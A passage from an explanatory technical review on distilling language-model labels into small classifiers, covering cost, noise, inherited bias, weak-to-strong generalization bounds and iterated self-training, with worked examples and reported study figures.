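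Even the most expensive teacher, GPT-5.3 Chat, cost much less than a radiologist would have. It labelled the 4,200 training reports for an estimated $76.40. Weng and colleagues add 31 cents for matching its answers to the original text and 6 to 12 hours of expert time for writing the prompt. Labelling by hand would have taken 63 to 126 hours. On these figures, the language model is cheaper once the expert earns more than $0.64 to $1.50 an hour. At an illustrative wage of $50 an hour, the training labels would cost $3,150 to $6,300 by hand and roughly $380 to $680 with the model. The hours spent on the prompt were reconstructed from logs, but they would have to be underestimated by a factor of five or more to reverse the comparison. Both methods also need gold labels for testing, which the estimate leaves out.

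Using a student afterwards saves even more. ALBERT processed the 1,200 test reports in 57 seconds for about one cent, while GPT-5.3 Chat took 35 minutes and cost $21.80. At those rates, a million reports would cost about $8 with ALBERT and about $18,000 with GPT-5.3 Chat.

### Weaker teachers and harder tasks

Teacher quality matters much more when the teachers differ more. Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, used two small teachers from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with three billion (3B) and seven billion (7B) parameters. The student was RoBERTa, trained on at most 5,000 texts per task. In IMDB, the student sorts film reviews into positive and negative; in Ecommerce, it sorts product listings into four categories; in Manifestos, it decides whether a sentence from a party manifesto is about the past, present or future; and in Toxic, it decides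 whether a tweet is hate speech, merely offensive, or neither.

Lu and Smith trained each student five times. The last three columns give the percentage of test texts that received the same prediction in all five runs.

| Dataset | Accuracy, gold labels | Accuracy, 3B labels | Accuracy, 7B labels | Same prediction, gold | Same prediction, 3B | Same prediction, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 93.84 | 93.33 | 92.95 | 90 | 89.68 | 86.56 |
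| Ecommerce | 96.26 | 66.05 | 92.74 | 95.24 | 70.14 | 69.35 |
| Manifestos | 83.56 | 66.02 | 71.51 | 82.04 | 50 | 30.45 |
| Toxic | 91.13 | 86.86 | 83.89 | 88.50 | 47.39 | 77.49 |

On film reviews, the source of the labels made almost no difference to the student's accuracy. On product listings, the 3B teacher's labels lowered the student's accuracy by 30 points, and the 7B teacher's labels lowered it by less than four. Lu and Smith don't report how accurate the teachers were, so we can't tell whether the 3B model mislabelled a third of the products or its labels were better than that and the student learned badly from them.

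Accuracy understates the damage to rare classes. Suppose 5% of the shop's messages concern product faults, and a student never predicts that category but sorts everything else correctly. Its accuracy is 95%, but its macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class, is only about 0.74 because one of the four classes scores zero. On Manifestos, macro F1 (multiplied by 100) was 79.38 with gold labels, 60.62 with the 7B teacher's labels and 41.91 with the 3B teacher's. Lu and Smith inspected the errors by hand and found that both teachers and students did worst on the rare classes.

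On Toxic, the student trained on the larger teacher's labels did worse. The three-point difference in accuracy could be chance, since accuracy with the 7B labels had a standard deviation of 5.3 points between runs. The drop in macro F1 from 65.18 to 56.53 is harder to attribute to chance, with five runs for each teacher. The larger model may have applied its own definition of hate speech more consistently than the smaller one, but Lu and Smith did not test this.

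Developers could easily miss the fall in agreement between runs, because most train the final model only once. With the 7B teacher's labels, all five runs agreed on fewer than a third of the manifesto sentences. If the shop's student were this unstable, retraining it on the same data would move many messages to a different category. The shop could detect this without gold labels by training the student twice and comparing the predictions.

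Lu and Smith's results are mixed on whether a larger teacher makes students more stable, though they conclude that it does not. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, fell from 52.72 with the 3B teacher's labels to 43.75 with the 7B teacher's on Manifestos, but rose from 57.29 to 68.49 on Toxic and slightly on Ecommerce.

### The part of the error that more data can't remove

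Lu and Smith also found that students trained on machine labels stopped improving earlier as the training set grew. Their experiments end at 5,000 texts, and for larger sets they rely on a curve from earlier work. To explain the plateau, they split the student's error in two. Let P be the true probabilities of the labels for a text, P_S the teacher's and P̂ the student's. The Kullback–Leibler divergence,

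KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P log(P / Q),

measures how far the probabilities Q are from P. It is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. With E for the average over possible training sets, the split is

student's error ≈ KL(P ‖ P_S) + E[KL(P_S ‖ P̂)].

The first term is the distance from the truth to the teacher, which the student cannot change. The second is the distance from the teacher to the student, which shrinks as the student trains on more of the teacher's labels. If the shop's teacher files messages about gift cards under billing, a student trained on 100,000 labelled messages will copy that error more reliably than one trained on 10,000.

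This is a sound explanation of how a plateau can arise, but as a formula it is only approximate. The exact relation is

KL(P ‖ P̂) = KL(P ‖ P_S) + Σ P log(P_S / P̂),

where the last sum weights the labels by their true probabilities and not by the teacher's. The two versions are close only if the teacher is nearly right. Suppose a message certainly belongs under returns, the teacher gives that category a probability of 0.8, and the student gives it 0.9. If all the remaining probability goes to billing, the approximate formula puts the student's error at 0.22 + 0.04, or about 0.27 before rounding. The student's actual error is 0.11, half the teacher's. Since neither term of the approximate formula can be negative, it implies that a student never improves on its teacher, and some students do.

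A lower limit on the divergence also doesn't set an upper limit on accuracy. In the same example, the teacher's probabilities are wrong but its most probable label is right, so a student that reproduced those probabilities exactly would sort the message correctly. With more data, the student settles on a wrong label only where the teacher's most probable label is wrong, as with the gift cards.

The split is even less informative about instability. Lu and Smith suggest that small fluctuations in the labels do more harm where the teacher is far from the truth, but they acknowledge having no rigorous account of how the teacher's error affects the variation between runs. Their data also can't be used to separate the two terms, because that would require knowing how accurate the teachers' labels are.

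### Copying the teacher's habits

*CHSM8* (Badanin, 2026) provides a more direct measurement. It presents a chess program that plays in whatever style the user describes. Training the program required written descriptions of how players had played in 30 million cases. The 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 wrote five descriptions for each of about three million cases. Labeling another 22.3 million with this teacher would have taken about 830 hours on a machine with four graphics processors. Badanin instead trained a one-billion-parameter student, which labeled them in about 14 machine-hours.

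Some of the chess labels are easy to check because the input includes a list of facts computed from the moves. A simple program can flag, for example, a description that praises a sacrifice when the player made none. The program checks five types of claim. On 384 test games, it found contradictions in 4.7% of the teacher's descriptions and 4.7% of the student's. After longer training, on all three million sets of descriptions, the student's rate was 4.5%.

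Equal rates don't prove that the student made the same mistakes on the same games, but Badanin's other experiments are strong evidence of copying because the student's error rate changed with the labels. He also used a second teacher, the Swiss model Apertus, which contradicted the facts in 16.5% of its descriptions, most often by inventing sacrifices. Students trained on a mixture of both teachers' labels had error rates of 14% to 19%. When he trained the student only on sets from Gemma 4 in which the program had found no contradiction, the rate dropped to 0.5%.

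That last figure makes the student look better than it is, because the same program selected the training data and graded the result. The program covers only five types of claim, so a wrong claim of any other type would pass both times. In a broader check, another language model judged that the facts supported about 88% of claims, both for the teacher and for a student trained on its unfiltered labels. Badanin does not report this check for the student trained on filtered labels.

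Geromel and Cimiano (2026), in *Improving LLM-based event extraction with annotation guidelines*, varied the proportion of machine labels in steps. Event extraction turns text into structured records. In "Jane married John", a model should detect a marriage from the word "married" (event detection) and identify the two people involved (argument extraction). Geromel and Cimiano took ACE 2005, a standard collection with human labels, and replaced the labels of a growing share of the training texts with labels from o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. They then trained four extraction systems on each mixture. Averaged over the four, the F1 scores (multiplied by 100) were:

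| Share of machine labels | Event detection | Arguments, exact match | Arguments, soft match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70 | 73 | 75 |
| 25% | 68 | 67 | 74 |
| 50% | 66 | 59 | 72 |
| 75% | 62 | 48 | 71 |
| 100% | 58 | 37 | 69 |

When trained on machine labels alone, the systems scored between 55.8 and 60.4 on event detection, close to the 60.3 that o3-mini reached with the same guidelines. Mixing machine labels with human ones lowered scores. The systems averaged 62 when 75% of the labels were machine-made, but scored 68 when trained on the human-labelled quarter alone. The shop may also do better with a few hundred gold labels alone than with 5,000 machine labels added, so it would be worth comparing the two first.

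The steep fall in exact matches comes mostly from phrase length. The guidelines in the prompt did not define where an argument begins and ends, and the method for merging o3-mini's five answers favoured the middle of a phrase. The teacher might mark "director" where the human annotators had marked "the company's former director". Under soft matching, which accepts any phrase inside the human one if its role is right, the score falls by only six points. Soft matching is lenient towards this teacher's errors because it accepts phrases that are too short but not ones that are too long. Even so, the comparison suggests that the students copied the teacher's convention about phrase length but still identified most of the events correctly.

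Classifiers can also copy a teacher's bias against particular groups of people. Nearly all of Törnberg's 19 models were more likely to call a text toxic when it was in African American English. Okpala and Cheng (2025), in *Large Language Model Annotation Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, had language models including GPT-4 and Llama 3 label seven hate-speech datasets and trained classifiers on those labels. The classifiers assigned tweets in African American English to categories such as hate or abuse more often than tweets in standard American English, and wrongly flagged them more often.

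Human labels would not have avoided this bias. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) reports it in classifiers trained on each of five sets of human-labelled tweets. According to the review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), another 2019 study found that classifiers trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive. Annotators in that study were less likely to call a tweet offensive when told its likely dialect. But when Okpala and Cheng mentioned the dialect in prompts to language models, the models flagged African American English more often.

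### When machine labels seem better than human ones

On some tasks, human labels are so inconsistent that machine labels might train a better student. Sharma, Agarwal and Sirts (2025) report such a result in *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions*. Cognitive distortions are biased patterns of thought, such as concluding from one failed interview that one will never find a job. The human labels came from an existing dataset of 2,530 messages written by people seeking advice. When two annotators labelled the same message, they agreed only 33.7% of the time.

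Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 label every message five times and kept the labels that appeared in at least four runs. They then trained MentalRoBERTa, a version of RoBERTa adapted to text about mental health, on either GPT-4's labels or the human ones. On naming the main distortion, the student trained on GPT-4's labels reached an F1 of 0.559, compared with 0.384 for the student trained on human labels. Both scores are averages over the classes, weighted by class size.

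However, Sharma and colleagues tested each student on labels from its own source, so the first score measures agreement with GPT-4 and the second measures agreement with the human annotators. Neither score measures how often a student is right.

Because the raw scores aren't directly comparable, Sharma and colleagues rescaled each one so that 0 stands for random guessing with the right class frequencies and 1 for a perfect score. This gave 0.438 for GPT-4's labels and 0.257 for the human ones. The rescaling corrects for one set of labels being easier to guess, but the students are still scored against different labels. The selection of messages also favoured GPT-4. When its five runs disagreed too much on a message, Sharma and colleagues removed that message from both the GPT-4-labelled and the human-labelled data, but they did not remove messages on which the human annotators had disagreed.

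As an independent check, three psychology experts, one of them a co-author, examined 101 messages that GPT-4 and the human annotators had labelled differently, without knowing which label was which. Their preferences split almost evenly between the two, and one expert rejected both labels in 45% of cases. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-4's labels are more predictable than the human ones, but not that they are more correct. Finding out which student is better would require testing both on the same data, labelled by people who had seen neither set of labels. Such a test would be hard to build for this task, since the three experts' agreement with one another was only 0.20 on a scale where 0 is chance.

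## When does a student correct its teacher's mistakes?

In Weng and colleagues' radiology study, ALBERT outscored Gemma 4 after training on Gemma 4's labels. A small model can outperform its teacher because it is fit to thousands of labels for one task at once. Correct labels on similar texts outweigh scattered mistakes, but the student learns mistakes that recur on similar texts as part of the task.

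### The commonest label among similar examples

Take a group of messages so alike that the student gives them all the same prediction, and suppose that they all belong to the same one of two classes. The teacher mislabels each message with probability η, independently of the others. If the student gives the right class a probability of p, its average cross-entropy on the teacher's labels is

L(p) = −(1 − η) log p − η log(1 − p).

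The slope of L is zero where (1 − η)/p = η/(1 − p), which gives p = 1 − η. If the noise rate is below one half, p is above one half, so the student predicts the right class for the whole group, including the messages the teacher mislabelled. If the noise rate is above one half, the student gets the whole group wrong, even the messages the teacher labelled correctly.

A small group can still contain mostly wrong labels by chance. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to stray from its expected value, puts the probability of this at no more than exp(−2n(½ − η)²), where n is the number of labels and η is the noise rate. With 25 labels and a noise rate of 20%, this bound is 1.1%, but at a noise rate of 40%, it takes 225 labels to get the same bound.

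With more than two classes, the right label only has to be more common than each wrong one for the student to learn it. Suppose the shop's teacher is right on 40% of a group of messages. If its errors spread evenly over the three other categories, each gets 20% and the student learns the right label. If the teacher labels the other 60% as billing, the student learns billing. *Prompt Candidates, then Distill* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar condition for a simplified classifier: to get every training example right, the share of correct labels must exceed the share of each wrong label by a certain margin. The same condition applies to the teacher, so the theorem doesn't explain how a student becomes more accurate than its teacher.

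### A class with two regions

The database papers that gpt-3.5-turbo labelled, described earlier, show what happens when the noise rate varies within a class. The teacher was right on 81.0% of papers in its best cluster, 21.6% in its worst and 64.7% overall. As an illustration, suppose that the class consisted of only two regions, an easy one with the best cluster's accuracy and a hard one with the worst cluster's. The share w of papers in the easy region then follows from

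0.810w + 0.216(1 − w) = 0.647,

which gives w ≈ 0.726.

A student that learns the majority label of each region labels every paper in the easy region correctly and every paper in the hard region incorrectly. It scores 72.6%, eight points above its teacher. It gains 13.8 points by correcting the teacher's errors in the easy region and loses 5.9 points on papers in the hard region that the teacher had labelled correctly. Anyone who looked only at the overall score would miss the student's failure in the hard region.

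The student can also score well below its teacher. If the teacher were right on all the papers in a region holding 30% of the class and on 45% of the rest, the teacher would score 61.5% and the student 30%.

This example assumes two labels, two regions, errors that fall at random within each region and enough papers to make the majority clear. The real class had eight clusters and four possible labels. With four labels, the correct label can be the most common even when its share is below one half. It can't be at 21.6%, because the other three labels would average 26%, so the prediction for the worst cluster still holds.

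The outcome also depends on which examples the student treats as similar. A student that couldn't distinguish the two regions would train on them as one group with 64.7% correct labels, and would get the entire class right. In the shop example, a student that did not use the words "gift card" would classify a request to return a gift card with the other returns, as the staff want. RoBERTa will almost certainly use those words, and a student too crude to do so would probably confuse other categories as well.

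### The expansion theorem

Strictly speaking, a frozen teacher at temperature zero makes no random errors. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) therefore treats the teacher as a fixed function and puts conditions on the data and the student instead. "Weak-to-strong generalization" means that a student outperforms a less capable teacher, as when OpenAI researchers trained GPT-4 on labels from the much older GPT-2. The paper's theorem doesn't require the student to be larger than the teacher.

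Lang and colleagues call the student's success on texts that the teacher mislabelled pseudolabel correction. Their account of it rests on three definitions:

- The neighbourhood of a text x is a set of texts similar to it, such as its paraphrases. If x′ is a neighbour of x, then x is a neighbour of x′.
- A student is robust at x if it gives x and all its neighbours the same label.
- Expansion measures how closely the correctly labelled texts of a class are connected to the mislabelled ones. Let U be a set of correctly labelled texts that some possible student would classify correctly and robustly. If U makes up more than a fraction q of the correctly labelled texts, its neighbours must make up more than c times that fraction of the mislabelled ones:

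P(neighbours of U | mislabelled) > c × P(U | correctly labelled).

Now let α be the teacher's error rate within the class, which must be below one half. Write err(f, y) for the student's error rate against the true labels and err(f, ỹ) for its rate of disagreement with the teacher, both within the class. The bound is

err(f, y) ≤ [2α / (1 − 2α)] × P(f is not robust) + err(f, ỹ) + α(1 − 3c/2).

The result holds if q is less than ¾(1 − 2α) and the share of texts on which the student disagrees with the teacher or is not robust is at most (1 − α + 3cα)/4.

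If c were zero and the student fully robust, the bound would be err(f, ỹ) + α. This holds trivially, because whenever the student is wrong, either it disagrees with the teacher or the teacher is wrong too. Expansion lowers the bound. Suppose the teacher is wrong on 10% of a class, c is 0.9, and a fully robust student disagrees with the teacher on 10% of texts. The student's error rate is then at most 6.5%, so it must have corrected some of the teacher's mistakes.

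The reason is easiest to see with two messages. Suppose the teacher correctly files "I'd like to send these boots back" under returns but files a paraphrase of it under billing. A student that is right and robust on the original gives the paraphrase the same label, and so gets it right too. To copy the teacher's mistake, it would have to call both messages billing, which adds a disagreement with the teacher on the original, or treat the two differently, in which case it isn't robust. Over a whole class, this argument gives

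P(f is right | mislabelled) ≥ c × P(f is right and robust | correctly labelled).

The gift-card messages fail the expansion condition. A paraphrase of a question about a gift card is still about a gift card, and the teacher mislabels all such questions. The messages therefore have no correctly labelled neighbours, so c is zero and the theorem does not guarantee any correction. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes recent theory in much the same way, saying that students inherit systematic mistakes unless the geometry of the data allows correction.

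Lang and colleagues prove a second theorem about texts that the teacher leaves unlabelled, for example because its confidence is too low. They use the term coverage expansion for a student's success on those texts. The theorem requires the unlabelled texts to have neighbours among both the correctly labelled and the mislabelled ones, in regular proportions. In the ideal case, with a fully robust student, c equal to 1 and q equal to 0, the student's error on unlabelled texts is at most

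(err(f, ỹ) − α) / (1 − 2α).

With a teacher error rate of 10% and a disagreement rate of 14%, that is 5%.

### How well the theorem holds up

Lang and colleagues tested the theorem on IMDb film reviews with a deliberately crude teacher. It labelled a review positive if "incredible" occurred more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" occurred more often, and otherwise gave no label. The student was a linear classifier on a pre-trained text encoder, and paraphrases served as neighbours. The student's figures below are the worst of five training runs.

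| True class | Expansion (c) | Teacher's error | Disagreement with teacher | Bound | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.848 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Positive | 0.497 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.35 |

The student corrected most of the mistakes on negative reviews but made no net corrections on positive ones, and the bound distinguished the two cases. On reviews where the two words appeared equally often or not at all, the student's error was 0.16 for negative reviews and 0.29 for positive ones, much better than guessing.

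These results come from a single dataset, with a teacher far simpler than a language model. The bounds in the table come from a tighter version of the formula, and the published figures reproduce them only if the share of non-robust texts is about zero, which is optimistic for a real student. Computing the true minimum expansion is intractable, so Lang and colleagues used the smallest value among several trained students. The true minimum could be lower, which would make the bound weaker. The shop couldn't use the calculation to predict whether its own student will correct errors, because it would need gold labels to know which texts the teacher had mislabelled.

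In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Enables Fully Automated De Novo Training of Multi-head Mask-RCNN Model* (2025), another group later computed the bound for a model that outlines cell nuclei in brain images. The model's error was 0.17, below both the bound of 0.32 and the teacher's error rate. This is consistent with the theory but doesn't test it severely, because the bound is nearly twice the observed error.

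Other theoretical work reaches the same result in different ways. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, show in simple models that a student can compensate for a teacher with too little regularisation (a constraint that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely). A student can also learn the easy features of a task from its teacher and rely on its own pre-training for the hard ones. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) links the size of the improvement to how much the student disagrees with its teacher. A student that reproduces every label can't improve on them, but disagreement alone doesn't show that a student has improved, because Weng and colleagues' students also disagreed with their teachers by making new mistakes.

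Whether the student improves on its teacher also depends on the mix of examples. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies a teacher that has learned a misleading cue from data in which some group is a minority. If the group's share is the same in the teacher's training data and in the unlabelled data, the student always improves on the teacher, given enough pseudo-labels. The gain shrinks with the square of the difference between the two shares and may disappear. Nobody outside the company that makes a commercial language model knows the group's share of its training data, so the shop couldn't check this condition either.

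### Scattered and concentrated errors in practice

Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, tested how much it matters which wrong label a message gets. Their tasks were close to the shop's, such as sorting support messages by topic and routing them to departments. A language model wrote 2,818 training messages and their labels. Khan and Misri then replaced some of the labels, either with a random wrong label or with the label that earlier students most often confused with the right one. The second method, for example, relabelled a block of login questions as password questions. They trained a student of about 395 million parameters on each version and tested it on 1,065 messages with unaltered labels.

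| Replaced labels | Labels left intact | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 86.9% |
| About 10%, at random | 90.7% | 86.7% |
| About 20%, at random | 80.6% | 83.5% |
| About 40%, at random | 60.9% | 78.1% |
| About 20%, to the most confusable option | 80.6% | 79.4% |

Random errors did surprisingly little harm. With 40% of the labels replaced at random, the student was still right on 78.1% of the test messages. Its average confidence fell to about 54%, close to the value given by p = 1 − η, though Khan and Misri also adjusted its confidence using some of the noisy labels. When the wrong labels were options easily confused with the right ones, accuracy fell by 7.4 points, more than twice the drop from the same number of random errors, and the student was slightly less accurate than its own training labels.

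In all of these cases the correct label was still the most common overall, so an ideal majority learner would have lost no accuracy, but real students have limited data for each type of message, and their groups of similar messages overlap. Each result with noisy labels comes from a single training run. Khan and Misri chose the confusable options using the test messages, which may exaggerate the harm. They also didn't try sending errors to a fixed but unrelated option, so the experiment can't show how much of the damage came from concentrating the errors and how much from their plausibility. A much simpler classifier based on word and character counts showed the same pattern over three runs, losing 6.9 points to random errors and 10.1 to confusable ones.

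The contrast was sharper at higher noise rates in Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement*. They trained a plain BERT classifier to compare with their method for making students resist wrong labels. On SemEval, a task of naming the relation between two nouns in a sentence, they corrupted about half of the labels in three different ways. BERT reached 65.1% accuracy when the errors were spread evenly over the classes, 59.8% when the chance of an error depended on the text, and 41.0% when all the mislabeled examples from a class received the label of one similar class.

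The majority argument explains much of this. SemEval has nine classes here, so if half the labels are wrong and the errors are spread evenly, each wrong class gets about 6% of the labels and the right class gets 50%. If all the errors go to one class, that class also gets 50%, and the student has no majority to learn.

Ye and colleagues trained BERT on labels from Llama-3-70b that were 51.0% accurate, and BERT scored 51.6%. When nearly the same share of labels was wrong but the errors were spread evenly, BERT scored about 13 points higher. Llama's accuracy varied widely between classes, and its errors followed relations between the classes. Ye and colleagues found similar confusions in three sets of language-model labels, although two of the sets came from the same model with different prompts.

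SemEval is small, with 1,749 training examples (fewer than 200 per class on average) and 600 test examples. Scores varied by two to three points between runs, so the score gap between evenly spread and text-dependent errors is less certain than the 24-point gap between evenly spread errors and errors towards one class. Ye and colleagues also chose the best version of each student using noisy validation labels, which gives higher validation scores to versions that agree with wrong labels.

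### Plain students against their language-model teachers

Ye and colleagues repeated the comparison on three more tasks: detecting forecasts in financial texts (NumClaim), sorting questions by the type of answer they ask for (TREC), and sorting newsgroup posts into 20 topics (20News). All figures are percentages. Prompts contain either no solved examples ("zero-shot") or some ("few-shot").

| Task and prompt | Correct training labels | Llama-3-70b on test set | BERT student on test set |
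|---|---|---|---|
| NumClaim, zero-shot | 91.7 | 89.9 | 90.5 |
| NumClaim, few-shot | 95.9 | 95.5 | 95.1 |
| TREC, zero-shot | 70.4 | 81.8 | 80.6 |
| TREC, few-shot | 69.7 | 84.0 | 77.7 |
| SemEval, zero-shot | 51.0 | 47.5 | 51.6 |
| SemEval, few-shot | 50.6 | 48.5 | 50.5 |
| 20News, zero-shot | 76.2 | 74.0 | 71.2 |

(Ye and colleagues head the figures for the training labels "noise ratio", but they make sense only as accuracy.)

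On the test set, the student beat its teacher, Llama, on SemEval but fell six points short of it on TREC with the few-shot prompt. Compared with the labels it had learned from, however, the student improved more on TREC, where the labels were 69.7% accurate and the student reached 77.7%. It may have corrected many errors and still lost to Llama because Llama was much more accurate on the test questions than on the training questions. On SemEval, Llama did better on the training texts than on the test texts, and the student was barely more accurate than its training labels. Neither comparison establishes whether the student corrected its teacher's mistakes, because the training and test texts differ.

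The result on 20News probably has a simpler explanation, the difference in input length. BERT received at most 128 tokens (words or parts of words) of each post, while Llama could process far more.

With four other teachers, the BERT student beat its teacher's test score on SemEval in seven of eight comparisons. The largest gain was with Llama-3.1-70b, where the teacher scored 52.7% and the student 60.3%. But the student's score was clearly higher than the accuracy of its training labels in only four of the eight.

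Xia and colleagues avoided this difficulty by comparing student and teacher on the same training texts. They used GPT-3.5 as the teacher and RoBERTa or a biomedical version of it as the student, and averaged three runs. The plain student was more accurate than the labels it had trained on in all six tasks. The gain ranged from 0.2 points on medical abstracts to 5.0 on TREC, where the labels were 71.1% accurate and the student was 76.0% accurate.

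When the teacher made many errors, the student still repeated most of them. On the TREC test set, GPT-3.5 scored 77.2%, its student 81.0%, and a student trained on human labels 97.8%. On customers' banking questions, which resemble the shop's messages, the figures were 68.9%, 72.4% and 93.3%. In both cases, GPT-3.5's student closed less than a fifth of the gap between its teacher and the student trained on human labels.

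### When students memorise wrong labels

A large enough network can learn the wrong label of one message without changing its predictions for similar ones. This memorisation undoes the averaging that corrects scattered errors. It tends to happen late in training. *Shape of Thought* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which networks learned consistent patterns before fitting individual wrong labels.

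Zhao (2023), in *Student as an Inherent Denoiser of Noisy Teacher*, observed the early part of this process in parsing, the task of working out a sentence's grammatical structure. The teacher was Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, and the student was T5-base, which has 220 million parameters. Zhao compared the student's parses of its training sentences with the teacher's labels after 1, 6 and 11 passes through the data. Partway through training, some of the student's parses were better than the labels it was learning from. The student also matched accurate labels sooner than inaccurate ones. Zhao suggests that Codex's errors were often peculiar to one sentence, so learning one error didn't help the student predict others.

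The evidence that the student later fitted the errors is indirect. In one variant, the student was going to retrain on its own output, so Zhao stopped the first stage after four passes because longer training would have led it to reproduce the teacher's labels. Even so, students that trained for the full 20 passes beat Codex on new sentences. With 50 human-labelled sentences available, the student scored 77.2 on news text and 65.6 on biomedical text, compared with 74.5 and 62.3 for Codex.

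Stopping training early probably won't remove the gift-card error, because the student is likely to learn such a consistent pattern early, along with the correct patterns.

More capable students may also copy more of their teacher's mistakes. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on the 8-billion-parameter version's answers to school mathematics problems. The student closed only 7% of the gap between its teacher and a student trained on correct answers. Shi and colleagues blame overfitting to wrong answers. After they removed the answers on which the teacher was inconsistent, the student closed 99% of the gap, which supports that explanation.

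A student can surpass its teacher even when it fits all of the teacher's wrong labels. In *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, Wu and Sahai (2025) analysed a linear classifier that exactly reproduces its teacher's labels, which are barely better than guesses. The student's accuracy on new examples approaches 100% with enough pseudo-labels but stays at the level of guessing with too few. The proof assumes normally distributed features and a student whose features emphasise the true pattern more strongly than the teacher's do. Under those conditions, the wrong labels affect the student's answers on the training examples but have almost no influence on new ones. Lang and colleagues' argument, which relies on the student being unable to fit the teacher's mistakes, therefore describes only one way for a student to surpass its teacher.

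## What should happen to errors when each student labels data for the next?

In design (c), the shop's first student labels messages for a second student, which labels messages for a third. In theory, early rounds can remove random errors, because a student can correct scattered errors in the labels it trains on. But consistent errors survive, and later rounds gradually lose correct patterns as well. Most of the proofs are for linear models, which are simple enough to solve exactly, so the proofs are a better guide to the direction of these effects than to their size.

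### Retraining a model on its own predictions

The simplest case has one model and one extra round of training. In *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy*, Das, Dhillon and colleagues (2025) train a model on noisy labels, use it to relabel the same examples, and train it again on its own hard labels. They prove that, under certain conditions, retraining makes the model more accurate.

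Their examples belong to two classes, +1 and −1, and each example x consists of d numbers. Along one direction, the classes lie on opposite sides of a gap, at least a distance γ from the middle. In every other direction the numbers are random and carry no information about the class. Each training label has the same probability p of being wrong, independently of the others, with p below one half. The first model is

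θ₀ = (1/n) Σ ŷᵢxᵢ,

where ŷᵢ is the noisy label of example i, and it predicts the sign of x · θ₀. In effect, each training example votes for its own label, with more weight the more it resembles x. The second model uses the same formula, with the first model's predictions in place of the noisy labels.

The noisy labels are wrong equally often everywhere, but the first model's mistakes cluster near the boundary between the classes, because further away the correct votes clearly outweigh the wrong ones. If the classes are well separated, few examples lie near the boundary, so the first model's predictions are much more accurate than the labels it learned from.

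Das and colleagues illustrate this with 300 examples, 50 features and 40% of the labels wrong. When the classes were farther apart (γ² = 0.5), retraining raised test accuracy from 89% to 97.67%. When they were closer together (γ² = 0.3), accuracy was 68% both before and after retraining.

The theorem requires p to be close to one half. For a fixed separation, it also requires the number of examples n to lie, up to constant factors, between

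[d / (1 − 2p)²] × log[d / (1 − 2p)²] and d² / (1 − 2p)².

The lower limit exists because retraining should help only if the first model is more accurate than the noisy labels, and no method can guarantee that with far fewer examples. The upper limit may be a by-product of the proof. Retraining helps more as the noise increases, because the bound on the first model's error shrinks exponentially with (1 − 2p)² and the bound on the second's with roughly 1 − 2p. At 40% noise, these factors are 0.04 and 0.2.

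The illustration has 300 examples, which is too few to test the theorem. At that noise level and the larger separation, the theorem requires more than 40 examples per feature, or over 2,000 in total. The illustration suggests that the effect also occurs outside the conditions of the proof.

One of their experiments resembles the shop's task. They trained a small version of BERT on news articles in four categories, after randomising the labels so that only about 35% were correct. The first model scored 69.2% and the retrained one 75.6%. Retraining only on articles where the prediction matched the given label raised the score to 81.0%.

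All of this depends on the errors being random. A student that has learned the teacher's error on gift-card messages would label them as billing again, so retraining wouldn't help.

### Why early rounds help and later ones hurt

Wu, Yang and Sun (2026), in *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts*, follow the errors over many rounds. Their models predict a number instead of a class. The algorithm has three steps:

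1. Fit a linear model to n examples with noisy labels.
2. Draw n new inputs and label them with the current model, adding no noise.
3. Fit a new model to these pseudo-labels alone, then return to step 2.

There are more features than examples, so many different models fit the labels perfectly, and the algorithm selects the one with the smallest coefficients. Training each new student therefore projects its predecessor's coefficients onto the directions that the n new inputs span, which keeps only the part that affects predictions on those inputs. With at least as many examples as features, every student is an exact copy of the one before.

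How much this matters depends on where the true pattern lies. In the simplest version, called the one-spike model, the inputs vary strongly in one direction, with variance s, and have variance 1 in all the others. The true coefficients point in the strong direction and have squared length r². The variance of the original label noise is σ², and τ is the number of features divided by the number of examples, minus 1. As the problem grows large, the test risk, which is the average squared difference between a student's predictions and the true values, approaches

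Rₜ = Bₜ + Vₜ,

where t = 0 is the model trained on the noisy labels. The systematic error is

Bₜ = r²s × [1 − (s / (s + τ))ᵗ⁺¹]²,

and the stochastic error starts at V₀ = σ²/τ + τsr² / (s + τ)² and then follows

Vₜ = Vₜ₋₁ / (1 + τ) + τr² × s²ᵗ⁺¹ / (s + τ)²ᵗ⁺².

The illustration below uses r² = 1, s = 25, τ = 1 and σ² = 1, which means there are twice as many features as examples. Each figure is rounded separately.

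| t | Systematic error (B) | Stochastic error (V) | Test risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 1.07 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 0.12 | 0.91 |

The third model, at t = 2, has the lowest risk. By t = 10 the risk is about 3.1, nearly three times its starting value, and it eventually approaches 25, the risk of a model that always predicts zero.

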